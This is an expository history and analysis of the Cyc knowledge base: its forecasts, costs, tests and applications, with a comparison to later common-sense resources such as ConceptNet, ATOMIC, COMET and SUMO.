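The saving depends on a complete classification, because the program assumes that two categories don't overlap if no chain of links connects them. If someone enters the moose but forgets to link it to the mammals, the rule implies that no moose is a mammal. Biologists had already arranged living things in branches that don't overlap, but most everyday categories are less neatly separated. For example, a thing can be both a pencil and a red object.

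Occupations are somewhere in between. Cyc had about a thousand of them in 1995, and Lenat reported that one assertion that professions are largely unconnected, and a thousand links such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced about a million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons". This rule is weaker than the one about taxons because a person can have two jobs.

Lenat concluded that the number of assertions in Cyc was "a red herring" as a measure, because his team wanted to build the knowledge base as quickly as possible, which usually meant writing fewer assertions. The number of concepts was no better, because a writer could refer to LiquidForm(nitrogen) without creating a concept for liquid nitrogen. Lenat and Marcus estimate that generalizing reduced the whole task from about a trillion person-hours to a few million.

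### From MCC to Cycorp

Cyc spent its first ten years at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where it didn't have to earn money. MCC was a research consortium that American companies set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Its head, Bobby Inman, had previously run the National Security Agency. When MCC wound down, Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, which began work at the start of 1995.

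Cycorp won its first substantial government contract in 1996. By 2005, about half of its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies. It had no debt, and its employees owned all the shares. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) named Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organizations that had used or experimented with Cyc. It also reported that, judging from a document Edward Snowden leaked, the National Security Agency had used Cyc to look for terrorist threats.

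Cycorp also tried to involve outsiders. In 2001 it released OpenCyc, which contained much of the upper part of the ontology but only a fraction of the assertions. Lenat planned to make the rest public two to two and a half years after it entered the main system. Cycorp also made a larger version, ResearchCyc, available for research. In 2005 it put a game called FACTory online, in which players marked statements as true, false or senseless, or said they didn't know. The game scored each answer by comparing it with the majority's. Some players spent 50 hours a month on it. Players' answers could help show whether a statement was true by default, but an ontologist still had to decide how far to generalize it and which microtheory to put it in.

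Cycorp released the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and stopped distributing it in early 2017, explaining that the fragment had diverged from the full system and that people were mistaking it for Cyc. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Between 2014 and 2016, as it was turning towards commercial customers, Cycorp took most of its tutorials and reference material off the public web.

Lenat died on 31 August 2023 (Digital Watch, *Limits of Rule-Based AI*), a month after he and Marcus finished their paper. In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, Marcus credited him as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment".

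Cycorp's website describes the company as a team of computer scientists, logicians and language specialists in Austin. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the computer scientist Yuxi Liu, who searched the archives and concluded that the project had failed. Liu later wrote to Cycorp to ask who was running it and how large the knowledge base had become, but received no reply.

### Forecasts and outcomes

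Lenat expected hand-writing to be a temporary stage, but the date when Cyc would start to learn mainly by reading kept moving.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team would encode 400 articles by about 1988 and the rest of the encyclopedia by about 1993 | By 1990 it had turned from the articles to what their readers already know |
| 1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn by reading in about 1995 | In 1995 people were still writing its assertions by hand |
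| 1995 | Lenat's hopes for reading and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high" | In 2006 reviewers judged about half of the sentences from one of Cycorp's reading systems to be correct |
| 2001 | The public would add 10 million assertions in 2002. Cyc would have 100 million by 2007 and know everything humanity knows by about 2011 | Cyc had 15 million rules in 2016 |
| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done, apart from knowledge of special fields such as finance | In 2023 people still checked every new assertion, and Cyc did not learn by reading on its own |

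Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also changed. In 1989 Lenat and Guha estimated that a million assertions covered about 0.1 per cent of common sense, and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 per cent before it could learn by reading. That implies at least 100 million assertions. In 1991 *Scientific American* put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. In 1995 Lenat described the original plan as writing a million axioms by hand, which his team had done by then.

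Cyc never reached 100 million, so the most demanding version of the forecast has not been tested, but it passed the two lower thresholds without starting to learn as Lenat had predicted. The obstacle was still the one he had identified at the start, translating English into logic. Cyc can turn CycL into stilted but readable English by filling in templates, but the reverse is much harder.

Lenat's forecasts of effort were far better. At a meeting at Stanford in 1983, he and several colleagues estimated that a project of this kind would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years, and by 2023 Cyc had taken about 2,000. But in 1986 he estimated that the complete job would take at least 250,000 rules, and probably twice that, whereas Cyc ended up with tens of millions.

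### Assertions, people and money

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) also mentions "tens of millions of rules" but is no more specific. The published numbers come from different people, who did not always count the same things.

| Year | Assertions | Person-years | Money | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 million | – | – | Lenat and Guha |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | $100 million in the first decade | Lenat; money from Cycorp |
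| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | – | $60 million | Cycorp, through the press; money from Liu |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | – | – | WIRED |
| 2023 | 25 million rules | 2,000 | – | Digital Watch; person-years from Lenat and Marcus |
| 2025 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | Liu's estimates |

The number of assertions didn't grow between 1990 and 1995 partly because the team was rewriting the knowledge base in its new language.

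The two early cost figures can't both be right, since the total can't have fallen from $100 million to $60 million. If the first decade cost $100 million and took 100 person-years, each person-year cost $1 million. Liu's total of $200 million comes to $100,000 per person-year, which is much more plausible for salaries. Cycorp's figure may include computers and other expenses, or it may just be a round number. According to Liu, about $25 million of the $60 million came from the military.

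The 1995 figure for person-years is also doubtful. Lenat wrote of "a person-century", but in the same article he mentioned dozens of people entering knowledge. Thirty people working for ten years would make 300 person-years.

Lenat had expected writing to get faster as Cyc grew, because writers would have less to do when they had more existing assertions to copy and connect. Whether it did depends partly on how much labor the first million assertions took. If they took 100 person-years, the team wrote 10,000 per person-year in the first decade and about 13,000 per person-year after that. If they took 300, the rate rose from about 3,300 to 14,000. These rates include the work of programmers, and the first decade also includes the design of the language. Even a fourfold increase over nearly thirty years is modest for a plan that relied on existing assertions making new ones easier to write.

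Liu found a sharper change, from about $5 per assertion between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This could mean that Cyc's existing knowledge had begun to make new assertions easier to write. But Cycorp was then doing more work for companies, and Liu points out that it is easier to formalize business rules that someone has already written down than to work out what everybody knows about fruit and vegetables.

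Lenat estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including finding, testing and correcting it. At that rate, 2,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each would produce three million rules. Cyc has roughly eight times as many, so the average assertion must have taken ten minutes or less. Many were probably much simpler than the rule about shared parts, perhaps just links such as "surgeons are doctors".

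## What tests, outside users and applications showed

Few people outside the project were able to check how much common sense Cyc's assertions covered. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994. The email *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a reply to a newspaper article about Lenat, describes some of what he found. Cyc could establish that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink, because it had no assertion that food and drink are normally different things. It had similar gaps about hunger and starvation, the planets and the sky.

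According to *CYC: Building HAL*, an essay on a university website, Pratt had prepared a list of questions that he never got to ask. The essay describes Cyc as an impressive experiment, but a bit unstable and reliable only within a narrow range. Pratt told *Stanford Magazine* that Cyc's reasoning and knowledge were not as good as advertised.

One default assertion, with exceptions for things like soup, would repair the gap about bread. But someone has to notice that the assertion is missing, and Cyc already had about a million others. A short session can't show how common such gaps were, but finding several so quickly was a bad sign, because hardly any adult would get these questions wrong.

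In 1993, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews of Lenat and Guha's book on Cyc. In their reply, Guha and Lenat made one of the project's more accurate forecasts when they wrote that Cyc's most promising short-term uses were "relatively 'mundane'" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets, better access to several databases at once and directed marketing.

Other people who wanted to try Cyc had trouble getting it. Phil Goetz wrote in a newsgroup exchange (Goetz and Sandvik, 1994) that Cyc was free, but users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and satisfy the project that their computers were secure. About seven months earlier, he had asked to use it for interactive fiction. MCC, which still ran the project then, promised to send the forms, but they never arrived.

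### Tests inside the company and for the military

Cycorp also ran its own tests. *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* (Jarrold, 2001) described four kinds, at a time when the testing system was still under development. Challenge tests gave Cyc problems to solve, and regression tests repeated old ones to check that new assertions hadn't broken anything. Integrity tests looked for faults in the knowledge base itself. The fourth kind examined what Cyc produced when it "ruminated" on its contents. Such tests help developers find mistakes, but they don't let outsiders compare Cyc with other systems.

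The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the High Performance Knowledge Bases programme from 1996 to 2000, with Cycorp among its contractors. The programme aimed to show that teams could quickly build systems with more than 100,000 axioms and use them to answer questions. To meet the evaluation's modest standard, a system had to do something interesting and keep working when its knowledge base reached a realistic size, which many earlier systems had failed to do.

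The email about Pratt's visit also discusses a Pentagon test, probably part of this programme. As the email's writer understood it, Cyc's trainers entered 300 pages of data and then queried the system about them. The writer thought Cyc was very good at this because it could combine facts and find inconsistencies within a subject its ontology covered. But the test let the trainers fill gaps in Cyc's knowledge in advance, whereas Pratt's questions could be about anything.

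A later DARPA programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tested systems on about ten pages of a biology textbook. It still had no independently established exam.

### A chemistry exam

The most informative outside test of Cyc's technology was the Halo pilot, which began in 2002. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to know whether existing methods could support a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would contain much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it.

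Vulcan hired three teams. The research institute SRI International led one, with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. The others came from Cycorp and from Ontoprise, a German company. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, covering reaction quantities, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. Their systems then took an exam modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American high school students take for college credit.

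The exam had 100 questions that the teams had not seen. They included a multiple-choice question about what sodium azide breaks down into when it inflates an air bag, and a question about why tap water conducts electricity well and pure water doesn't. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither left out nor added information. The exam therefore didn't test whether the systems could understand English. Three chemistry professors then graded each answer and its explanation separately.

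| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team started with | A library of general concepts | Nothing | OpenCyc and parts of the full Cyc |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | About 70% | About 70% | Slightly over 50% |
| Overall rank for correct answers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running time in the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Running time after improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 hours |

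Cyc's time in the exam is too low, because its server crashed and the restarted system ran until the time limit.

Most graders gave all three systems more than 40 per cent for correctness, which is comparable to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5. Human candidates averaged 2.82. Members of the SRI team note in the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* that a 3 was enough for college credit at some leading universities. The result was better than Vulcan had anticipated, because it had deliberately set a test that it expected to expose the technology's weaknesses.

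Cycorp lost marks on the multiple-choice questions partly because of how Cyc chose its answers. Cyc first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to rule out the wrong ones. This sometimes left more than one option, and answering with several letters earned no marks. On the 25 questions that asked for detailed, mostly numerical answers, Cyc did slightly better than the other two systems.

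The last 25 questions are more relevant to Lenat's theory because they went a little beyond the syllabus and some required a limited amount of common sense. Cycorp's system had 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc, 8,000 more from the full Cyc and 1,000 new ones, which made its knowledge base about a hundred times the size of either rival's. The organizers expected this to help, but SRI did clearly better, and Cycorp could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge, which also partly explained why its system was slow.

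Cyc also got the lowest marks for explanations. It automatically put every step of an argument into English, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The graders rarely found mistakes in them but complained that the chemistry was "buried" under routine arithmetic. The other teams had written templates for the steps that a chemist would want to see.

The SRI team worked backward from 50 sample questions to the knowledge needed to answer them, and four chemists condensed the textbook into a 35-page summary of laws and terms. Cycorp started with the textbook's general principles to avoid fitting its assertions too closely to the samples, then had to redo much of the work when it turned to the questions. This supports Bobrow and Stefik's advice to write some knowledge, test it and then write more. After the exam, the teams that had not used chemists said they would use them in future.

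All three systems failed on some questions. One question was about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of HNO₃. The systems had the relevant knowledge (the subscript means three oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the 3 in front means three molecules) but no method for comparing two things and reporting how they differ. Another question was why the usual calculation gives a very dilute acid the pH of a base. None of the systems could answer it because they couldn't reason about their own calculations.

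Encoding the 70 pages cost the teams about $700,000 each, or $10,000 a page. At that rate, encoding a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million.

The exam was a poor test of common sense as a whole, since Vulcan chose chemistry partly because the selected chapters needed little outside knowledge. But Lenat had also predicted that a broad knowledge base would make it easier to add a new subject. Halo tested that prediction on a small scale, and a company that built its knowledge base from scratch did better than Cycorp with about the same funding.

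### Researchers who tried to use it

Outsiders could use ResearchCyc, Cycorp's research version, to look for benefits that a four-month project might have missed. The most encouraging result came from Samuel Sarjant and colleagues, who in 2009 enlarged ResearchCyc's common-sense knowledge by about 30 per cent. Their program used simple text patterns and Wikipedia's fact boxes to propose new assertions, and Cyc checked the proposals against what it already held. The existing knowledge base helped with learning by filtering these proposals, though it did not read the text itself.

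Most researchers found ResearchCyc hard to work with. In a 2010 study, Conesa and colleagues assessed its usability for people outside Cycorp and found that choosing a microtheory was slow. By then ResearchCyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels below the top of the hierarchy. A user who can't find the right microtheory can't easily tell whether a fact is missing or stored elsewhere.

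The organizations that used Cyc reported few results. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had accomplished. Several organizations had evaluated Cyc privately, but none had published its findings. Outsiders also could not tell how much of the knowledge base covered common sense and how much covered specialties such as medical records or terrorism.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that most AI researchers considered the project an elaborate failure, and that this view was common even among specialists in knowledge representation. Davis thought one convincing demonstration, on a task of Cycorp's choosing, would improve Cyc's reputation. IBM had given such a demonstration with Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Cycorp never took up the suggestion in public. Marcus and Lenat's 2023 paper gave worked examples, such as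 the smiling parent, but no test scores.

### What customers used it for

The best-documented application is at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, where doctors used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." (A pericardial window is an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart to drain fluid.)

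Cyc suggested possible translations of parts of the doctor's request, and the doctor picked the right ones. Cyc then combined them into a formal query, searched the clinic's database and showed why each patient qualified. By 2012 Cyc was one part of a larger system with a database of 120 million triples.

Lenat said in 2019 that the work had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base. Of the assertions that Cyc used to answer the doctors' queries, 95 per cent were already in it before the work began. This is the strongest published evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful in practice. But it shows only how often Cyc used that knowledge, not how much worse a system without it would have done. A specialist program might skip many of the general steps because its developers had already built the results of those steps into the database.

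American intelligence agencies were important customers after the attacks of September 2001. Cycorp built them the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, because most were particular facts rather than general rules.

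When asked in a 2006 demonstration which American city would be most vulnerable to an anthrax attack in summer, Cyc chose Phoenix and gave its reasons, but its answer is hard to check. According to a 2003 press report, Cyc had suggested that terrorists might send anthrax by mail, six months before somebody did. The same report said Cyc had also produced a scenario in which a thousand dolphins carrying explosives attacked the Hoover Dam, which is implausible because the dam is in a desert and holds back fresh water. To judge Cyc as a forecaster, we would need a count of all its suggestions, not just the most memorable ones.

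Businesses used Cyc for more routine work. The search engine Lycos used it to work out which meaning of a search term a user wanted, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline probably used it to manage a thesaurus of chemical and medical terms. Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems, and a large bank that Cycorp does not name used it to track its technical staff's expertise. Other customers wanted to predict oil pump breakdowns or find the causes of faults in computer chips.

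None of these customers published a comparison with a simpler system. Liu, whose 2025 essay is the most thorough search of the records, found only standard uses of expert systems and data integration, similar to what companies such as Oracle and IBM sell. In unconfirmed anonymous accounts, some former employees have written that programmers often met deadlines by hand-writing algorithms for a single task, and that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out the answers from general principles. Cycorp stayed in business for decades without debt, so its customers presumably got something worth paying for, but that could have been good rules about a narrow subject, such as oil pumps, rather than common sense.

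### Why Cyc did not begin to learn by itself

Liu concluded that Cyc had failed and might never reach "intellectual maturity". This is hard to dispute if Cyc is judged against Lenat's original plan, since it still doesn't learn from books or do its own research. However, in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) say the field still wants a comprehensive knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc. The paper has 32 authors, including Michael Witbrock, who used to work at Cycorp.

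In 2023 Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc as a reasoner that can show each step of an argument and where it came from. Two years earlier Cycorp had argued that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs large amounts of data and can't explain its results. The last point needs updating, because language models now readily explain their answers, though an explanation may not match how the model reached the answer. Cyc's record of its own steps is therefore still an advantage. But this defence applies to questions that someone has already put into CycL. It doesn't explain why Cyc still couldn't read after people had written tens of millions of rules for that purpose.

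Secrecy alone can't account for the failure, because Cycorp's own staff had the whole system and decades to work on it. But secrecy did keep outsiders from finding faults or building on the work, and shared tests might have shown much earlier that Cyc's progress in reading had stalled.

Another explanation is that Cyc had no contact with the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that intelligence has to develop from sensing and acting. Lenat and his co-author Edward Feigenbaum called this a "mystical worship of physical embodiment". Later evidence favours Lenat on this point, because language models trained only on text learned to work out what pronouns refer to. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because text records an enormous amount of people's experience of the world, and Cyc's ontologists could type in only a little of it.

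The success of language models does more to undermine Lenat's bet against learning from data. Besides the pronouns, Lenat (1995) thought statistics could not settle how to translate "water" into Japanese, which has separate words for hot and cold water. If Mary fills a kettle with water and, once it whistles, fills her cup from it, the translator needs to know that the water was cold at first and hot later. In 2020 Lenat was still pointing to the poor results of models such as GPT-2 on a large collection of pronoun puzzles. Language models now handle both kinds of problem routinely.

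Liu points out that Lenat's position comes close to contradicting itself. Lenat held that understanding English requires common sense, and that a neural network can't acquire common sense without a large knowledge base to start from. Yet in his last paper he hoped language models would translate English into CycL for Cyc. If they can do that, then by his own argument they must already have a good deal of common sense, which nobody entered by hand. So a machine can learn to read without a hand-written knowledge base. This doesn't explain why Cyc, which had one, could not learn to read.

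Cyc may still have known too little, as Pratt's questions suggested in 1994, or assertions in logic may be the wrong form for much of what people know. Copeland called Cyc the most severe test so far of the idea that a machine can be intelligent by manipulating symbols, and found Cyc's treatment of substances and causes weak.

An early mistake shows why it is difficult to choose between these two explanations. Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it was melted, because it had an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and nothing to stop it from extending this to the statue. Lenat could say that an assertion about statues was missing, and add one. A critic could say that people don't need a separate rule for statues, sandcastles and snowmen, because they can picture what melting or crumbling does to a shape. Adding the assertion would correct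 the answer whichever of them was right, so the correction doesn't favor either explanation.

The Halo exam suggests that having too few assertions was only part of the problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed in 1991 that intelligence needs only enough knowledge, not some sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. But the three systems could not explain the two 3s in the question about HNO₃ because they lacked a way to use the knowledge they had. Programmers would have had to supply one, as they supplied Cyc with its thousand or so reasoning modules.

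Better evidence would come from measuring how well Cyc read as its knowledge base grew. If Cyc lacked only knowledge, its accuracy should have risen steadily. The published figures are too few, and cover tasks too different, to show a trend. In 1994 Guha and Lenat wrote that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in *USA Today* news stories, and that Cyc could then interpret most of those if it knew all the names in them. The 2006 system that got about half of its sentences right was instead searching for new facts and translating them into CycL.

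Liu found only four examples of English sentences that Cyc had translated into CycL, among them "Bill Clinton sleeps" and "A girl is on a white lounge chair". None contains an ambiguity that would trouble a reader. The software company ABBYY also built a universal language by hand, for machine translation. It spent more than $80 million before realizing in the early 2010s that it could not compete with Google's statistical system. Two expensive failures of the same kind suggest that the choice of representation was more to blame than a shortage of assertions. But ABBYY's language was also unfinished, as Lenat would have understood the word, because nobody had written down everything its readers knew.

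## Knowledge bases that kept to simple links

Cyc's ontologists had to learn a formal language, CycL, and then choose quantifiers and a microtheory for each general statement. In 2000 Push Singh of the MIT Media Lab launched Open Mind Common Sense, a website where anyone could type in everyday facts in plain English. Singh had considered using CycL, but did not expect the public to learn it. In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (2002), he pointed out that ordinary people already have the knowledge that Cyc's small team was writing down.

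The Open Mind Common Sense website offered about 25 activities. Volunteers completed sentences such as "A hammer is for ___" or described photographs. In another activity, they read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then added what the story left out, such as that Bob wanted to feel better. By 2002, about 8,000 people had entered 400,000 pieces of knowledge. By 2004, the site had 700,000 sentences from 14,000 people.

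### Reasoning in English

Singh wanted to avoid translating these sentences into logic, the step that had held Cyc back. His program Reformulator matched patterns in simple English sentences and produced new sentences from them. If someone typed "My cat is sick" into a search engine, the program combined this with stored sentences such as "A cat is a kind of pet" and "People care about their pets", then searched for "call a veterinarian".

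One of its rules replaces a noun with the name of a wider category, which turns "My cat is sick" into "My pet is sick". That inference is correct, but the same rule would turn "Healthy cats purr" into the false "Healthy animals purr". Singh's example also needs the opposite replacement, from the stored sentence "A veterinarian helps sick animals" to "A veterinarian helps sick pets", which none of the listed rules allows. Readers accept it because they take the stored sentence to cover sick animals in general. In logic, the quantifiers determine which of these replacements is valid.

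### From sentences to links

Singh and his colleagues built ConceptNet, a semantic network, from the volunteers' sentences. Liu and Singh (2004) describe in *ConceptNet* how a program compared each sentence with about fifty patterns. "A knife is used for cutting" fits the pattern for UsedFor, and "A dentist can pull teeth" fits the one for CapableOf. The program then removed articles, tenses, plural endings and modal verbs from the phrases, so that "an apple" and "apples" became the same node.

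The program also added links of its own. If most of the fruits in the network were sweet, it recorded that fruit is sweet. It could also extract from "A lime is a sour fruit" that a lime is a fruit and that limes are sour. A program that applied a category's properties to its members could then conclude that limes are both sweet and sour. ConceptNet counted how often people had stated each link and how often the program had inferred it, and gave inferred links less weight.

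This version had 1.6 million links between 300,000 nodes. About 1.25 million of the links were vague associations, such as the one between "wedding dress" and "veil", and roughly 400,000 had a specific relation. Cyc also had about 1.6 million assertions at the time, but Liu and Singh warned against comparing the totals.

*ConceptNet 3*, by Havasi, Speer and Alonso, replaced the weights with a single score. A statement started at 1 and gained a point whenever another person entered it independently, and users could vote it up or down. The highest-scoring statement in English was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered. The new version also merged phrases more aggressively, dropping common short words and sorting the remaining word stems alphabetically, so "live to work" and "work to live" would become the same concept.

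### What "birds can fly" leaves open

Havasi and colleagues give "birds can fly" as an example of a CapableOf statement. As a triple it is:

(bird, CapableOf, fly)

Nothing in the triple settles which birds it covers. It has at least four readings, and a program that learns about a new bird, Tweety, should draw a different conclusion from each:

| Reading | What follows about Tweety | Does one penguin make it false? |
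|---|---|---|
| All birds can fly | Tweety can fly | Yes |
| Most birds can fly | Tweety probably can, if we know nothing else about her | No |
| A typical bird can fly | Tweety can, unless something known speaks against it | No |
| Some birds can fly | Nothing | No |

The English sentence is generic and doesn't specify how many birds can fly either, but a person who reads it also knows about penguins and chicks. A program can't get the proportion from the score, which only counts the people who entered the statement. It also can't apply one reading to the whole relation. "Dentists can pull teeth" is true of nearly every dentist, while "people can speak Basque" would be an equally good CapableOf statement and is true of very few people.

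ConceptNet 3 introduced negative links, so a volunteer could record that penguins can't fly. But Havasi and colleagues gave no rule for choosing between that link and the more general one that birds can fly. About 1.8 per cent of the English links were negative.

### How good the links were, and who used them

In 2002, judges rated 75 per cent of a sample of the volunteers' sentences as largely true and 85 per cent as largely making sense. According to *Volunteers created the web* (2005), an early evaluation classed about 47 per cent of the sentences as general statements and 16 per cent as specific facts, such as Eritrea being part of Africa.

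Five other judges looked up concepts in an early version of ConceptNet and found little noise, but 11 per cent of the concepts they tried were missing. The judges chose most of these concepts themselves, and Liu and Singh acknowledged that people asked for "common sense" tend to think of the most obvious examples.

Havasi and colleagues compared ConceptNet's is-a links with WordNet's. Among links whose words were in both networks, WordNet confirmed 45 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the words at random. They examined ten of the links that WordNet did not confirm. Five were valid links that WordNet lacked, such as biking being a sport. Another came from "Babies are fun", which the program had misread as placing babies in a category called "fun".

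Students at MIT built working applications on ConceptNet within a semester. One application suggested photographs to someone writing an email, another produced a phrasebook for situations such as eating in a restaurant, and a third predicted the next word of a text message. *Beating Common Sense*, a survey of such projects, calls these uses "fail-soft". A user can ignore a badly chosen photograph, so the program doesn't need to be right every time.

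By 2016 ConceptNet had grown to more than 21 million links and 8 million nodes, in many languages. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) report in *ConceptNet 5.5* that 18.1 million of the links came from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. Most of the growth was therefore in knowledge about words.

Speer and colleagues used ConceptNet to improve word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for related words. On analogy questions from an American college entrance test, their combined system got 56.1 per cent right, compared with 48.6 per cent for the best earlier embeddings they tried and 57 per cent for the average college applicant. The system used only how strongly two words were connected and ignored the type of link, such as UsedFor or CapableOf. People still use ConceptNet this way. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), for example,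 describes collecting sets of related concepts from it, after removing duplicates and long phrases.

### ATOMIC: what happens before and after

ConceptNet had relatively little about events and their consequences. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, collected 877,108 if-then statements about 24,313 everyday events, which they took from stories, books and lists of idioms. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to answer questions about each event in their own words. There were nine relations, including these five for the event "X pays Y a compliment":

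| Relation | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X did it | To be nice |
| xAttr | What X is like | Caring |
| oReact | How Y feels | Flattered |
| oEffect | What happens to Y | Y smiles |
| oWant | What Y wants to do next | Return the compliment |

In ATOMIC, the letters X and Y work like variables in logic and show who does what. ATOMIC can therefore store both "X breaks X's arm" and "X breaks Y's arm", which have different consequences.

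The statements still have no quantifiers. This causes trouble with the relation xNeed, which records what X had to do before an event. For "X drinks coffee", acceptable answers include that X needed to brew coffee and that X needed to buy coffee. Read as strict rules, these imply that everyone who drinks coffee has both brewed it and bought it. The workers meant them as alternatives, but a list of triples has no way to mark them as such.

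### Language models as authors

Sap and colleagues also trained neural networks to produce answers for new events, but judges accepted fewer than half of them. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, did better by starting from GPT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text. They trained it to produce the third part of each triple from the first two, such as "have energy" from "take a nap" and Causes.

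| Statements | Share that judges accepted |
|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 86.2% |
| COMET trained on ATOMIC, top answer | 77.5% |
| COMET trained on ATOMIC, ten answers per question | 56% |
| COMET trained on ConceptNet, top answer | 91.7% |

The figure for ten answers is low partly because the right answer was often "none", which the model could give only once.

COMET produced "mango is a fruit", although the only fact about mangoes in its training triples was that people use them for salsa. A copy without GPT's earlier training on ordinary text produced "mango is a spice", so the right answer came from that earlier training. COMET also made mistakes that no volunteer would seriously make, such as giving "your finger" as the location of a finger.

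*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) extended ATOMIC to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. One new relation, HinderedBy, has more than 100,000 entries recording what might prevent an event. For example, an allergy may stop X from adopting a cat. They are the closest these projects came to stating exceptions, but each is a separate triple that doesn't override any other statement.

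Hwang and colleagues had workers rate 3,000 triples from each of four collections. The workers accepted 91.3 per cent from the new ATOMIC, 88.5 per cent from the old one and 88.6 per cent from the common-sense part of ConceptNet. They accepted only 41.7 per cent from TransOMCS, a collection of 18 million triples that a program had extracted from sentences on the web. Accepted triples included those rated "sometimes true or likely" as well as "always or often true", so "Birds can fly" would pass even though some birds can't. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether a program can safely apply the statements to a new case.

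GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, scored about 12 points lower in the same study than a much smaller model that Hwang and colleagues had trained on the new triples. They concluded that hand-written collections still contained knowledge that language models could not easily express.

A year later, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to generate the collection. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, they prompted it with numbered examples from ATOMIC and obtained 165,000 events and 6.46 million triples for seven of the relations. This cost about $6,000, against an estimated $40,000 for the 609,000 triples that people had written for those relations. They also trained a second model, the critic, on human judgements of which triples were correct. After the critic removed the doubtful ones, the machine-written triples were more accurate than the human ones.

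West and colleagues also report greater diversity, but not for every relation. GPT-3's million triples about how X feels contain about 2,000 different answers, while the 62,000 human-written ones contain about 12,000. *CAR* (2023) reports that models trained only on the larger collection answered common-sense questions no better than models trained on the original ATOMIC.

Some developers used COMET to supply facts to a logic program. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) describes a system that queries COMET for what has to happen before an action, such as pouring coffee before drinking it. Language models can now answer most such questions directly, so a separate model is largely unnecessary for this purpose. Researchers now also use language models to generate whole knowledge bases without starting from a hand-written collection.

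### SUMO: full logic, free of charge

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is a public project that, like Cyc, uses full logic. Niles and Pease, in *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, presented it as a starting point for a standard that engineers, philosophers and information scientists were developing under the engineering association IEEE. SUMO defines very general terms on which people can build ontologies for particular subjects. It is written by hand in a logical language with quantifiers, which can distinguish "every Swede has a king", where the king is the same for all, from "every Swede has a mother", where the mother varies.

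SUMO had 15,784 terms and 218,952 axioms, including 7,575 rules, on 21 May 2026, according to its *Knowledge base statistics* (2026). About 2,000 of the rules go beyond ordinary predicate logic, many of them to deal with time, belief or obligation. Nearly all the axioms that are not rules are facts without variables, and most of those facts relate just two things, as a ConceptNet link does.

| | Size | Cost | Main uses |
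|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 21 million links | Free to use | Text applications, word embeddings |
| ATOMIC, 2020 version | 1.33 million triples | About 6 cents per triple to write | Training language models |
| SUMO | 218,952 axioms, 7,575 of them rules | Free to use | Search, linguistics, automated reasoning |
| Cyc | About 25 million rules | 70 cents to $5 per assertion to write, by Liu's estimates | Business and government applications |

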